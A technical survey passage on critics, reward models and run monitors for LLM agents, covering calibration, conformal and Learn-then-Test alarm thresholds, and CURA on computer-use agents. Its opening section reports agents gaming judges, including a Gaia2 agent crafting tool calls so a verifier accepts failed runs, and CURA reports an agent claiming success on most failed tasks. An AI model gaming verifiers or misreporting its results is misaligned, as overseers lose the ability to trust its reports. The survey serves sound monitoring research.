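The agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) edit videos by calling software tools. Their training reward combined the final outcome with a judge's scores for individual turns. With a fixed weight on the judge's scores, the outcome reward declined after update 30 while the judge's scores continued to rise. The trained agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of steps before delivering a video. The environment cut off 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. Gathering evidence had probably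 indicated progress early in training, but the agent later earned reward for it without finishing the task.

Agents can also find weaknesses in a judge of finished runs. In *Gaia2* (2026), a tool-use agent trained against a model-based verifier learned to write tool calls that led the verifier to accept failed runs. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output. In mathematics, *Stop Summation* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) both describe models that learned to give empty or irrelevant answers because a process reward model scored such answers highly.

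### How failures change during training

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, examined how an agent's failures change as it learns. They ran early, middle and late training checkpoints of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on the same held-out tasks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, then plotted the descriptions by similarity of meaning. In WebShop and in DeepSearch, where the agent answers questions by searching for documents, the most common causes shifted substantially between training phases. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the failures were more varied and some causes persisted. The plots show that the mix changed but don't measure by how much. Such a change affects a monitor's recall in the same way as switching to a different agent.

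Li and colleagues propose a training method called ECHO, in which a critic learns alongside the agent:

1. The agent attempts a task and receives the official score s₀, between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the run and the score and writes eight separate pieces of advice.
3. The agent tries the task again eight times, once with each piece of advice, and each new attempt receives a score s₁.
4. The agent's reward is s₁. The critic's reward is ln[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)], which gives more credit for improvements near a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05.
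5. Training updates both models on the same batch.

The researchers compared ECHO with a version with a frozen critic and with ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic. The table gives final scores out of 100.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B, no critic | Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | Qwen3-4B, ECHO | Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
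| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Freezing the critic lowered the final score in every case, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller agent and 6.0 for the larger one. The paper gives 9.25 for the smaller agent, which doesn't match its own results. In ScienceWorld, both agents scored about ten points lower with a frozen critic than with none. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent followed redundant or irrelevant advice.

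The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the critic becoming outdated. The frozen critic was apparently the original language model, so it had never learned to give useful advice for these tasks. Training a critic for a while and then freezing it would separate the two explanations. The critic also reads a finished run and its official score, so it explains a result rather than predicting one. Its advice did change a lot as both models learned. In WebShop, general guidance fell from 62% of the critic's advice early in training to 9% late, while advice about a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

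### Two coding verifiers with the same selection results

How well a critic selects among finished runs poorly predicts how well it will work as a training reward. Shum and colleagues (ICLR 2026) show this with two outcome reward models. Each model takes a coding run and its patch as input, and the run's score is the probability the model assigns to a "Yes" verdict.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
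|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing among several runs | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.095 higher than B | 0.095 lower than A |
| Calibration error | About a third of B's | About three times A's |
| Result as a training reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Selection depends only on which run scores highest, but in training the agent makes 16 attempts at each problem and every score affects the update. Shum and colleagues therefore add two criteria, classification accuracy (measured by AUROC) and calibration. At an AUROC of 0.80, the failed run scores higher in 20% of pairs of one successful and one failed run, which pushes the agent in the wrong direction. Calibration matters because a score of 0.9 for runs that succeed 60% of the time exaggerates the reward.

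Both criteria are sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove that they caused the collapse. Each verifier learned from 20,000 runs, but A's runs came from several agents and sources, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one other agent and one source, with four failures for every success. The AUROC is also pooled over 500 tasks, so part of A's advantage could come from recognizing hard tasks. That wouldn't help in training, where the algorithm compares only attempts at the same problem. Measuring AUROC within each task would be a more direct test.

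Perfect calibration isn't enough to make a critic useful for training, though Shum and colleagues argue that it leaves the average training update unbiased. A critic that gives every run the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but an agent can learn nothing from it. And if the critic's score is the only reward, making every score 0.20 too high has no effect on training, because the training algorithm subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts and divides by their standard deviation.

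Shum and colleagues trained their final critic, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 runs. An agent trained with SWE-RM's scores as its only reward improved faster at first than one trained on test results, but improved less later, which they attribute to errors in the scores. It still matched the agent trained on test results on four other coding benchmarks. An agent trained on the scores of a poorly calibrated critic, which had learned from 5,000 runs, did much worse. It reached 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% for the agent trained on SWE-RM's scores.

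### Training on a frozen critic alone

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agents propose changes to machine-learning programs, and testing a change can require an expensive training run. A critic reads summaries of the old and new programs and predicts whether the change will improve, worsen or not affect the result. On held-out examples, the larger of two critics was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

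In one experiment, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to propose changes using only this frozen critic's verdicts, without real tests. Its performance generally improved throughout 160 training steps. Taking the majority of several verdicts worked somewhat better than using a single verdict, but using more than 16 added little.

This shows that a frozen critic doesn't always fail quickly, but the test was unusually favorable. The researchers report the 160-step experiment on only two tasks, clustering and graph generation, and the critic's training data included examples from both. The critic also judged single ideas rather than long runs, and it never read the agent's own argument for its idea. Gemini 3.1 Pro implemented each idea and wrote a neutral summary. This removed an obvious way for the agent to influence the verdict, but an agent could still influence a monitor that reads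 its reasoning.

### Labeling the current agent's runs

The most direct remedy is to run the current agent, label the prefixes it reaches and retrain the critic. The idea comes from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a 2011 method for learning from demonstrations. A learner that copies an expert soon makes a mistake and reaches situations the demonstrations don't cover. DAgger therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert to label the situations it reaches, and adds them to the earlier data before retraining. For a success predictor, the labels must come from the current agent's outcomes, not from an expert.

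Choudhury's three training rounds in ALFWorld followed this pattern, but without a frozen critic for comparison, the contribution of the new labels is unknown.

When a critic is retrained for an updated agent, the older data should probably be kept. Shum and colleagues trained critics on runs by the agent under test, runs by Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture of both. For the smaller of the two agents tested, the AUROC was 0.785 with its own runs, 0.778 with Claude's and 0.804 with the mixture. For the larger agent, the figures were 0.727, 0.728 and 0.751. The agents didn't change during this test, so it shows that varied data helps, but not how to keep a critic accurate as an agent learns.

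New labels also show how much selection has inflated the scores. Suppose a random sample of 200 prefixes from separate runs has an average score of 0.70, but only 52% of the runs succeed. The critic then overestimates the success rate by 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The sample has to include high-scoring prefixes, because selection concentrates the errors there.

### Refreshing the critic during training

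A developer must also decide how often to retrain the critic. ECHO updates it with every batch. Training with ECHO took 11% to 25% longer than training without a critic, but most of the extra time came from the agent's second attempts rather than the critic.

Bai and colleagues tested updating the critic during a search for better programs. The model proposing changes stayed the same, but the programs it started from kept improving, so further gains became harder to find. The updates used only tests that the search had already run. The table gives average final scores over four tasks.

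| Critic | Frozen | Rewarded for correct verdicts | Trained with measured results as hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 54.2 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| 35 billion parameters | 52.8 | 52.9 | 57.5 |

In the last column, a copy of the critic that could read the measured results served as the teacher for the one that could not. This helped both critics on all four tasks, while rewarding correct verdicts helped in only four of the eight cases. Bai and colleagues suggest that as improvements became rarer, the critic could be right more often by predicting failure, which is useless for choosing between ideas. Similarly, when an agent's success rate changes, a refreshed monitor may become more accurate overall just by learning the new rate, without getting better at detecting runs that are going wrong.

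### Reweighting old labels

Instead of collecting new labels, a developer can give more weight to old runs that the current agent would be more likely to produce. For a run that continues from a given prefix, the weight is

w = [π_new(a₁ | h₀) / π_old(a₁ | h₀)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_{T−1}) / π_old(a_T | h_{T−1})]

where h₀ is the prefix and a₁ to a_T are the later actions. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out because they are the same for both agents.

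In the toy shopping task, the old agent corrected a wrong shirt size one time in three, and a better agent corrected it nine times in ten. Suppose 100 of the old agent's runs reach a basket with size L. About 33 correct the size, and 30 of those succeed. Runs with the correction get a weight of 0.90 / 0.33 = 2.7, and the others get 0.10 / 0.67 = 0.15. The weighted success rate is 0.81, which equals the better agent's value. If the old agent had never corrected the size, there would be no successful runs to reweight.

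The weights become unstable in long runs. If the new agent chooses each of 30 recorded actions with 1.2 times the old probability, the run's weight is 237; with 0.8 times, it is 0.001. A few runs with large weights can then determine almost everything the critic learns.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply this kind of weighting to reward models that learn from pairs of answers. They test it on chat and summarization, where the weight depends on the probabilities of two complete answers. They prove that without the correction, the reward model can remain wrong for the current policy even with unlimited data. The correction makes the error shrink as the number of labels grows, but the bound on that error is proportional to the largest possible weight, so a largest weight of 10 requires roughly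 100 times as many labels as a weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They tested the correction on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model scored the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time without the correction and 73.6% of the time after two rounds of it. More frequent retraining gave worse results, perhaps because each new reward model also required a new value function, which was inaccurate at first.

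Little of this gain seems to come from the weights. To keep them stable, the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, replacing the original policy with the latest one as the reference. In a separate test with one correction, this change alone raised the preference rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6%. The experiments therefore offer little evidence that reweighting would keep an agent's critic accurate, especially over long runs.

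### Mixing in real outcome checks

Evidence from agents more strongly supports combining a critic's scores with real outcomes. Shum and colleagues gave a coding agent a base reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests, 0 if it failed and −0.5 if the run was unfinished, then added a score between 0 and 1 from their critic, SWE-RM. A failed run could therefore never receive a higher reward than a successful one, however much the critic overrated it. The agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone.

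The video-editing experiment shows that including real outcomes isn't enough if the critic's weight is too large. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent still benefited from step scores early in training, when it seldom succeeded, and later learned from outcomes alone.

If real checks are expensive, a developer can reserve them for uncertain cases. In Bai and colleagues' main training experiment, the critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 of the verdicts agreed, that verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the system tested the idea. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a real test, so 10,000 tests covered about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller model's average score was 18.8 before training, 19.6 after training with every idea tested, and 25.2 after training with the critic. The larger model improved by a similar amount.

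However, the rule doesn't catch the critic's confident mistakes. On held-out examples, it sent about 70% of the critic's errors for testing, so the other 30% would have gone directly into the reward, where training can reinforce them. Testing a small random share of the confident cases would show whether such mistakes are becoming more common.

### Keeping the alarm critic out of the training reward

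A developer can also use one critic to train or guide the agent and a separate one for alarms. In the example with eight equally good actions, the first critic overrates its top-scoring action by 0.14 on average. A second critic with independent errors would not have this bias, so an alarm that fires below 0.30 would again catch 69% of the poor prefixes instead of 5%.

Independence is hard to achieve, because two critics that share a base model or training data tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second critic would still overrate the winner by 0.07. Training the critics separately and from different base models should help, as should giving them different inputs, such as test results for one and the agent's text for the other. Developers also shouldn't use the alarm critic to choose which version of the agent to deploy, because that would select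 for its errors too.

None of the experiments above tests this separation on agents, so the case for it rests on the statistics of selection. The separation also does not address changes in how the agent fails, so the alarm critic still needs fresh outcomes after each major update. A developer can supplement these outcomes with runs whose correct verdict is known. *Gaia2* altered correct action sequences in ways that either preserved or broke the solution, then checked whether its verifier distinguished the two.

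## Turning scores into alarms with a known error rate

Even if a critic stays accurate, the operator needs a rule for when to act on its score. Calibration can turn the score into a realistic probability, but the false-stop rate also depends on how often the monitor checks a run and on what successful runs normally look like.

### From a raw score to a probability

Platt scaling, which FailFast uses, fits two numbers, a and b, to past runs with known outcomes. If s is the raw score, the calibrated probability of success is

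p = σ(a·s + b)

where σ is the same function as in a scalar critic. The fit minimizes the cross-entropy between p and the outcomes. Suppose an agent states its confidence as a percentage, s is the logarithm of the stated odds, and the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −1. A stated confidence of 0.95 then becomes 0.62, and 0.90 becomes 0.52. As long as a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

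Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never decreases, so it is more flexible but more likely to overfit a small sample. With any of these methods, a single curve for all steps can be right on average but wrong at particular stages of a run. A developer can fit separate curves for early and late steps or add the step number as an input.

### Scoring the forecast at every step

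A live monitor makes a series of forecasts, so a good evaluation has to reward accuracy at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score. If F(t) is the forecast at step t and Y the outcome, the score of a run with T steps is

TPS = w(1)·S(F(1), Y) + … + w(T)·S(F(T), Y)

In the logarithmic version, S is ln F(t) if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F(t)) if it fails, so a score closer to zero is better. The default weights decrease evenly from the first step to the last. For four steps, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

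This score *elicits* the value at every prefix, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability of success at each step. In the toy shopping task, the true probability of success with a wrong-size basket was 0.30. Over many runs that reach this basket, a forecast of 0.30 scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 0.65 scores −0.86. The truthful forecast can still score worse on a single run. In the run where the agent corrected the size, the true values score −0.50 overall, while a constant forecast of 0.65 scores −0.43.

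Two common alternatives lack this property. *Trajectory calibration error* reduces each run's forecasts to one number, such as their average, then sorts runs into bins by that number and compares each bin's average with its share of successes. Suppose half the runs have a 0.9 chance of success and half have 0.1. Forecasts that match these chances and a constant forecast of 0.5 both have zero calibration error, but their logarithmic scores are −0.33 and −0.69.

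A *collapsed Brier score* also reduces each run to one number, then squares the difference between that number and the outcome. If the number is the last forecast, earlier forecasts don't affect the score. If it is the average forecast, exaggerating can lower the expected error. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step and rises to 0.9 at the second. Reporting both truthfully gives an average of 0.70 and an expected squared error of 0.130. Reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9 at the second step raises the average to 0.75 and lowers the expected error to 0.113.

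Raghu and colleagues scored the stated confidence of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 agent in 201 customer service runs from τ²-Bench. The agent nearly always stated a confidence of about 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats (units of the natural logarithm), from 5.66 nats worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate to 0.008 nats better. The AUROC changed by only 0.01, because the researchers fitted separate curves to different parts of the data. Calibration corrected the probabilities, but the agent's confidence still contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

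The size of the improvement is partly due to how severely the logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If a run fails, the penalty is 3.0 nats for a predicted success probability of 0.95 and 6.9 nats for 0.999. The Brier version has bounded penalties, so it suits an operator who doesn't want a few extreme forecasts to dominate the result.

Step limits create a further complication. If the operator will always use the same limit, a run that reaches it has simply failed. The outcome is missing only if the question is whether the agent would have succeeded with more time. For that case, Raghu and colleagues weight the two possible scores by q, the probability that the agent would still have succeeded from the cutoff:

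q·ln F(t) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − F(t))

Estimating q requires continuations from the cutoff. Without them, the researchers set q to zero, which counts the run as a failure.

This choice mattered on WebShop, where 145 of 308 usable runs reached the limit. Those runs averaged 30 steps and completed runs averaged 10, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. The calibrated forecasts scored −0.816 on completed runs alone and −0.657 with the cut-off runs included. The score rose because the forecasts were fairly low, and low forecasts score well on runs counted as failures, so the rise doesn't mean the forecasts were better. Another signal, whose average forecast was above 0.5, scored 2.07 nats worse with the cut-off runs included.

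The method assumes that the cutoff is unrelated to how the run was going, apart from what the prefix already shows. Raghu and colleagues excluded another 192 runs that ended because of malformed output, since such errors probably make success less likely. A monitor that stops runs because they look bad also violates the assumption, so the method cannot evaluate a monitor on runs that the monitor stopped.

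### Calibrated probabilities don't set the false-stop rate

Stopping every run with a success probability of 10% or less can stop far more than 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs would succeed and that a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 800 of the 1,000 a success probability of 0.10. Stopping those 800 runs would stop 80 of the 200 successes, a false-stop rate of 40%. Calibration determines only the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded.

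Repeated checks add a second problem. If each check of a successful run has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 checks is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

Real checks are not independent because neighboring prefixes share most of their text. The true figure is therefore often below 26%, but an operator cannot calculate it from the 1% alone.

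The remedy is to treat each run as one observation. A rule that stops a run when its failure score crosses a threshold stops a successful run only if that run's highest score is above the threshold. The developer lets a set of runs finish, keeps the successful ones, records each one's highest score, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores exceed it. This accounts for any number of checks and any dependence between them. *StopLoss* sets its threshold this way.

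In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) compared such thresholds with simpler rules. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-stop rate of 40%, a simple rule that stopped a run whenever its success score fell below 0.40 stopped 60% of successful runs. Isotonic regression also failed to reliably keep false stops within the limit. A threshold on the maxima stopped 12% of successful runs, but it caught 36% of failures, compared with 84% for the simple rule. Operators would rarely accept a 40% false-stop rate, so the comparison is more useful for showing how the rules differ than for choosing a setting.

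### One crossing, several votes or several in a row

Requiring more than one crossing reduces false alarms from isolated high scores. The table assumes 30 independent checks of a successful run.

| Alarm rule | False-stop rate if each check crosses 1% of the time | Crossing rate per check that gives a 5% false-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 26% | 0.17% |
| Two crossings in total | 3.6% | 1.2% |
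| Three crossings in total | 0.33% | 2.8% |
| Two crossings in a row | 0.29% | 4.3% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because all four rules have the same false-stop rate there. A rule that requires two crossings in a row can use a much lower threshold, so it can detect failures that raise the score moderately for a long time. But it may miss a failure that appears in only one step, and it always waits at least one step after the first crossing.

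Requiring consecutive crossings helps less with real monitors than the table suggests. FailFast can count votes in total or in a row. It reads the last eight steps at each check, so one misleading command can affect eight consecutive scores. Counting total votes has a different weakness, because a long successful run has more chances to collect votes than a short one.

Each rule still reduces to one number per run. If the rule requires two crossings in total, the number is the run's second-highest score. If it requires two in a row, the number is found by taking the lower score from each pair of neighboring scores, then the highest of those. The developer can set the threshold on these numbers in the same way as on the maxima. Choosing among rules requires separate data, because picking the best-looking one on the same calibration runs would invalidate the stated error rate.

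### Conformal thresholds and the 59-run minimum

A *conformal* threshold uses only the rank order of the maxima. With n successful calibration runs and a permitted false-stop rate of α, the threshold is the maximum at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th, so four maxima lie above it. A new successful run's maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five are above the threshold. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this rule to stop a model's reasoning and proves that the chance of crossing the threshold at any check is at most α.

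The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new run and the calibration runs were equally likely to have come in any order. It doesn't require an accurate critic. The guarantee would still hold with random scores, but the monitor would catch only about 5% of failures.

If successful runs normally get higher failure scores as they continue, a single threshold can be too high early in a run and too low later. For robots, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) sets a separate threshold for every time step. These thresholds form a band, and a new successful run stays inside it for its whole length with probability 1 − α, again assuming exchangeability.

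The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose actual false-stop rate is well above α. An operator who will use one threshold for months may prefer a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that this threshold has a false-stop rate of at most 5%.

That takes at least 59 successful runs. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false stops in n independent successful runs would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%). In general, Sadhuka and colleagues require

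n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With fewer runs, their procedure never raises an alarm.

| Permitted false-stop rate | Successful runs needed with no false stop | With one false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These counts include only successful runs, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time needs about 295 runs to reach 59. The runs also have to be independent, so 59 successes on six tasks are much weaker evidence than 59 successes on different tasks. And 59 is only the minimum. With that few successes, the threshold has to be at or above the highest maximum in the sample, so failure recall can be low.

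### Learn-then-Test

*Learn-then-Test* gives the same kind of high-confidence guarantee and also works for alarm rules with several settings. For a single threshold, the procedure is as follows:

1. List possible thresholds before looking at the calibration data, from the highest, which raises the fewest alarms, to the lowest.
2. Run the complete alarm rule with the first threshold on n successful runs and count the false stops, N.
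3. Calculate the probability of N or fewer false stops if the true rate were exactly α. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) gives this p-value as the binomial sum Σ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to N.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, accept the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one accepted.

A longer list doesn't require a stricter standard, because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) uses the same sequence of tests to choose a threshold for ending a model's reasoning.

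For example, with 100 successful runs, a 10% target and 95% confidence, a threshold with four false stops passes because its p-value is 2.4%, while one with five fails because its p-value is 5.8%. To pass, a threshold therefore needs an observed false-stop rate of at most 4%, well below the target. This margin shrinks as the sample grows.

### Betting against success

Another approach accumulates evidence during the run. The monitor acts like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at every step that the run will fail, at odds that would be fair if it were going to succeed. On successful runs, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar, and the sequence of wealth values is called a *martingale*. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on a successful run is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20, and the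 limit holds however many checks it makes.

If the developer knew the score distributions exactly, the best wealth to use would be the probability of the observed scores in failed runs divided by their probability in successful runs. By Bayes' rule, this equals

[(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

where g is the probability of success given the scores so far and π is the overall success rate. If 60% of runs succeed, the wealth reaches 20 when g falls to 7.0%. If only 20% succeed, g has to fall to 1.2%. A fixed probability threshold ignores this difference.

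Developers have to estimate g, and errors in the estimate can make the bets unfair. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a modern variant of Ville's threshold with estimated ratios, and it exceeded the permitted false-stop rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. Their own method keeps the ratio as the score but sets the threshold using the highest ratio reached in each successful run. With a permitted rate of 40% on HotpotQA, it stopped 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failures. The threshold on the original scores had caught 36% of failures, so combining the scores over time helped considerably.

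### CURA on computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, August 2026) applied these methods to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark covering browsers, office programs and other software. In 64 of the 71 failures, it ended by claiming success, so its own reports were little help in finding them.

The monitor reads only the records that the surrounding software already keeps. At each step it updates six signals:

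- how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step's duration, output length, reasoning length and screen change are for that type of action
- how much the new screen differs from a prediction learned from successful runs
- the number of output tokens
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the recent screens are

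The monitor standardizes the signals and adds them into a step score, with signs chosen in advance so that higher values mean more risk. It keeps a running total of this score, as Dubey's monitor does, with an allowance of 0.5 per step, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold at 95% confidence, using only successful runs held out from fitting the signals.

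Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times, each time splitting the successful runs into separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing. They also certified two simpler alarms in the same way, one based on output tokens and one on step count.

| Target false-stop rate | False-stop rate on held-out successes, CURA | Failure recall, CURA | Failure recall, tokens | Failure recall, step count |
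|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The held-out false-stop rate exceeded the target in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the certificate allows. The certificate therefore worked about as intended on new runs of the same agent.

CURA's advantage over simpler alarms is less certain. The results in the two baseline columns come from the same runs used to set the baselines' thresholds, which favors the baselines slightly. When Kumar and colleagues measured CURA the same way at the 10% target, it caught 30 of the 71 failures, while each baseline caught 24. On finished runs, a score combining CURA's signals had an AUROC of 0.828, which was not significantly higher than the 0.802 for total token count.

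In that measurement, the median alarm came 31 steps before the end of a failing run. CURA caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several programs, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the document editor and media player. Most of the missed runs ended quickly with a confident wrong claim, which left little for a running total to accumulate, and a certified false-stop rate does not protect against such failures.

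### Learning when to raise an alarm

A fixed threshold triggers an alarm at the same score whether or not the next few steps are likely to show if the agent will fail. In June 2026, *When Evidence is Sparse* presented a monitor that learns when to raise the alarm, using only the final outcomes of past runs. The researchers tested it on three kinds of dialogue and on AppWorld and ALFWorld.

Three language models first read complete failed runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating. On average, the first such turn came 63% of the way through AppWorld runs and 69% of the way through ALFWorld runs. The models knew how the runs ended and, like the language models that judged the Matplotlib run, may have marked where the failure became visible rather than where the chance of success dropped.

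Copying the outcome to every prefix gives most of these uninformative turns a failure label. A second model therefore gives each turn a risk score s(k) and a weight π(k), with weights that sum to 1. The prediction for the whole run is the weighted sum π(1)s(1) + … + π(T)s(T). Training compares only this sum with the outcome, so the model can learn to put most of the weight on a few decisive turns. Since the weights depend on the complete run, another model learns to approximate them from the prefix. The final predictor combines the largest contributions so far with an ordinary prefix score.

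With the same simple threshold rule, the new predictor raised the best accuracy from 0.748 to 0.768 on AppWorld and from 0.925 to 0.946 on ALFWorld. The gain was larger in customer support dialogues, from 0.695 to 0.813.

A separate policy, α-STOP, decides at each turn whether to raise the alarm. It is trained first to imitate a threshold rule, then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions and penalizes delay. The setting α controls how much accuracy matters relative to earliness, and an operator can change it without retraining. The researchers measured the trade-off by *hypervolume*, the area covered by a method's combinations of accuracy and earliness.

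| Alarm method | Hypervolume, AppWorld | Hypervolume, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted frontier model with a threshold | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| New predictor with a threshold | 0.712 | 0.887 |
| New predictor with α-STOP | 0.744 | 0.896 |

Learning when to raise the alarm helped on both agent benchmarks, but only slightly on ALFWorld. On AppWorld, the small monitor took 0.11 seconds per decision, compared with 3.5 seconds for GPT-5.2.

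This α is a preference, not an error rate. The training objective weights false alarms and missed failures equally, and the policy has no guaranteed false-stop rate. An operator who needs a guaranteed rate could test the trained policy at several settings on new successful runs and use Learn-then-Test to choose a setting. The researchers did not test the monitor on unfamiliar agents, and they expect that changing the agent may require retraining parts of the monitor.

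### Where the guarantees stop applying

Calibrated guarantees hold only for the distribution that produced the calibration runs. A new agent or a new mix of tasks voids them, even if the critic and threshold stay the same. Kumar and colleagues kept their monitor unchanged after a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, replaced the one that wrote the agent's plans, and the false-stop rate tripled. They also refitted the finished-run score from scratch on a different computer-use agent, where it predicted failure less well than run length alone.

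The certificate depends only on successful runs, so the false-stop rate stays within its limit if the only change is that the agent fails more often or in new ways. For the same reason, the certificate would not show a fall in recall.

The guarantee is also an average over the task mix. Suppose 90% of successes are on easy tasks, where the monitor stops 1% of them, and 10% are on hard tasks, where it stops 41%. The overall false-stop rate is 5%. If hard tasks later supply half of the successes, it rises to 21%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. CURA's false-stop rate on its calibration runs was 6.6% overall but ranged from zero for the image editor to 10.8% for tasks involving several programs. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the monitor detects bad runs or just hard tasks, which is what within-task AUROC measures.

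A false-alarm rate above the limit is easiest to detect while the monitor only records scores and doesn't stop runs. With a 5% limit, about five of the next 100 successful runs should cross the threshold at some point. If the true rate were 5%, ten or more would cross only 2.8% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate.

Once the monitor stops runs, the log no longer shows whether those runs would have succeeded, which this check requires. To estimate this, the operator can let a random share of flagged runs continue. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of 1,000 runs, 40 of those continue, and ten succeed. About 50 of the 200 flagged runs would then have succeeded if none had been stopped. If 550 of the other 800 runs also succeed, the estimated false-stop rate is 50 / (550 + 50) = 8.3%. With only 40 continued runs, the 95% range is about 5% to 13%, so the estimate would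 be a warning but not proof of a breach. The operator can see a sudden rise in the alarm rate sooner, but it could mean either more failures or more false alarms.

For monitors that output probabilities, the log should also show, for each agent, the average forecast at the moment of the alarm minus the observed frequency of the outcome. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* calculated this gap for ten models on SWE-bench Verified, each with a predictor trained without that model's runs. The predictor stopped a run when its confidence in success or in failure first reached 0.95.

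Most differences between agents were small after correcting for their overall success rates. Two errors persisted under every check on that benchmark. Confidence in success was about 0.14 too high for GPT-5 mini, and confidence in failure was about 0.11 too high for Claude Opus 4.6. The second error matters more for a failure alarm, because more of the stopped runs would have succeeded than the forecasts implied. An average over all ten agents could easily have hidden that error.

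## When stopping a run early saves more than it costs

The simplest response to an alarm is to end the run and leave the task unsolved. This saves the cost of the remaining steps, but the monitor costs money to run, and each false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, after the operator has already paid for part of it. Even a monitor with a reliable false-stop rate can therefore raise the cost per solved task.

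### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent solves S tasks at a total cost of C, including its failed runs, so each solved task costs C/S. The operator then adds a monitor. Let g be the share of C that stopping avoids, m the monitor's own cost as a share of C, and r the false-stop rate. The cost per solved task becomes

C(1 − g + m) / [S(1 − r)]

which is lower than C/S only if

g − m > r

Stopping therefore pays only if the share of spending it saves, after paying for the monitor, exceeds the share of successes it loses.

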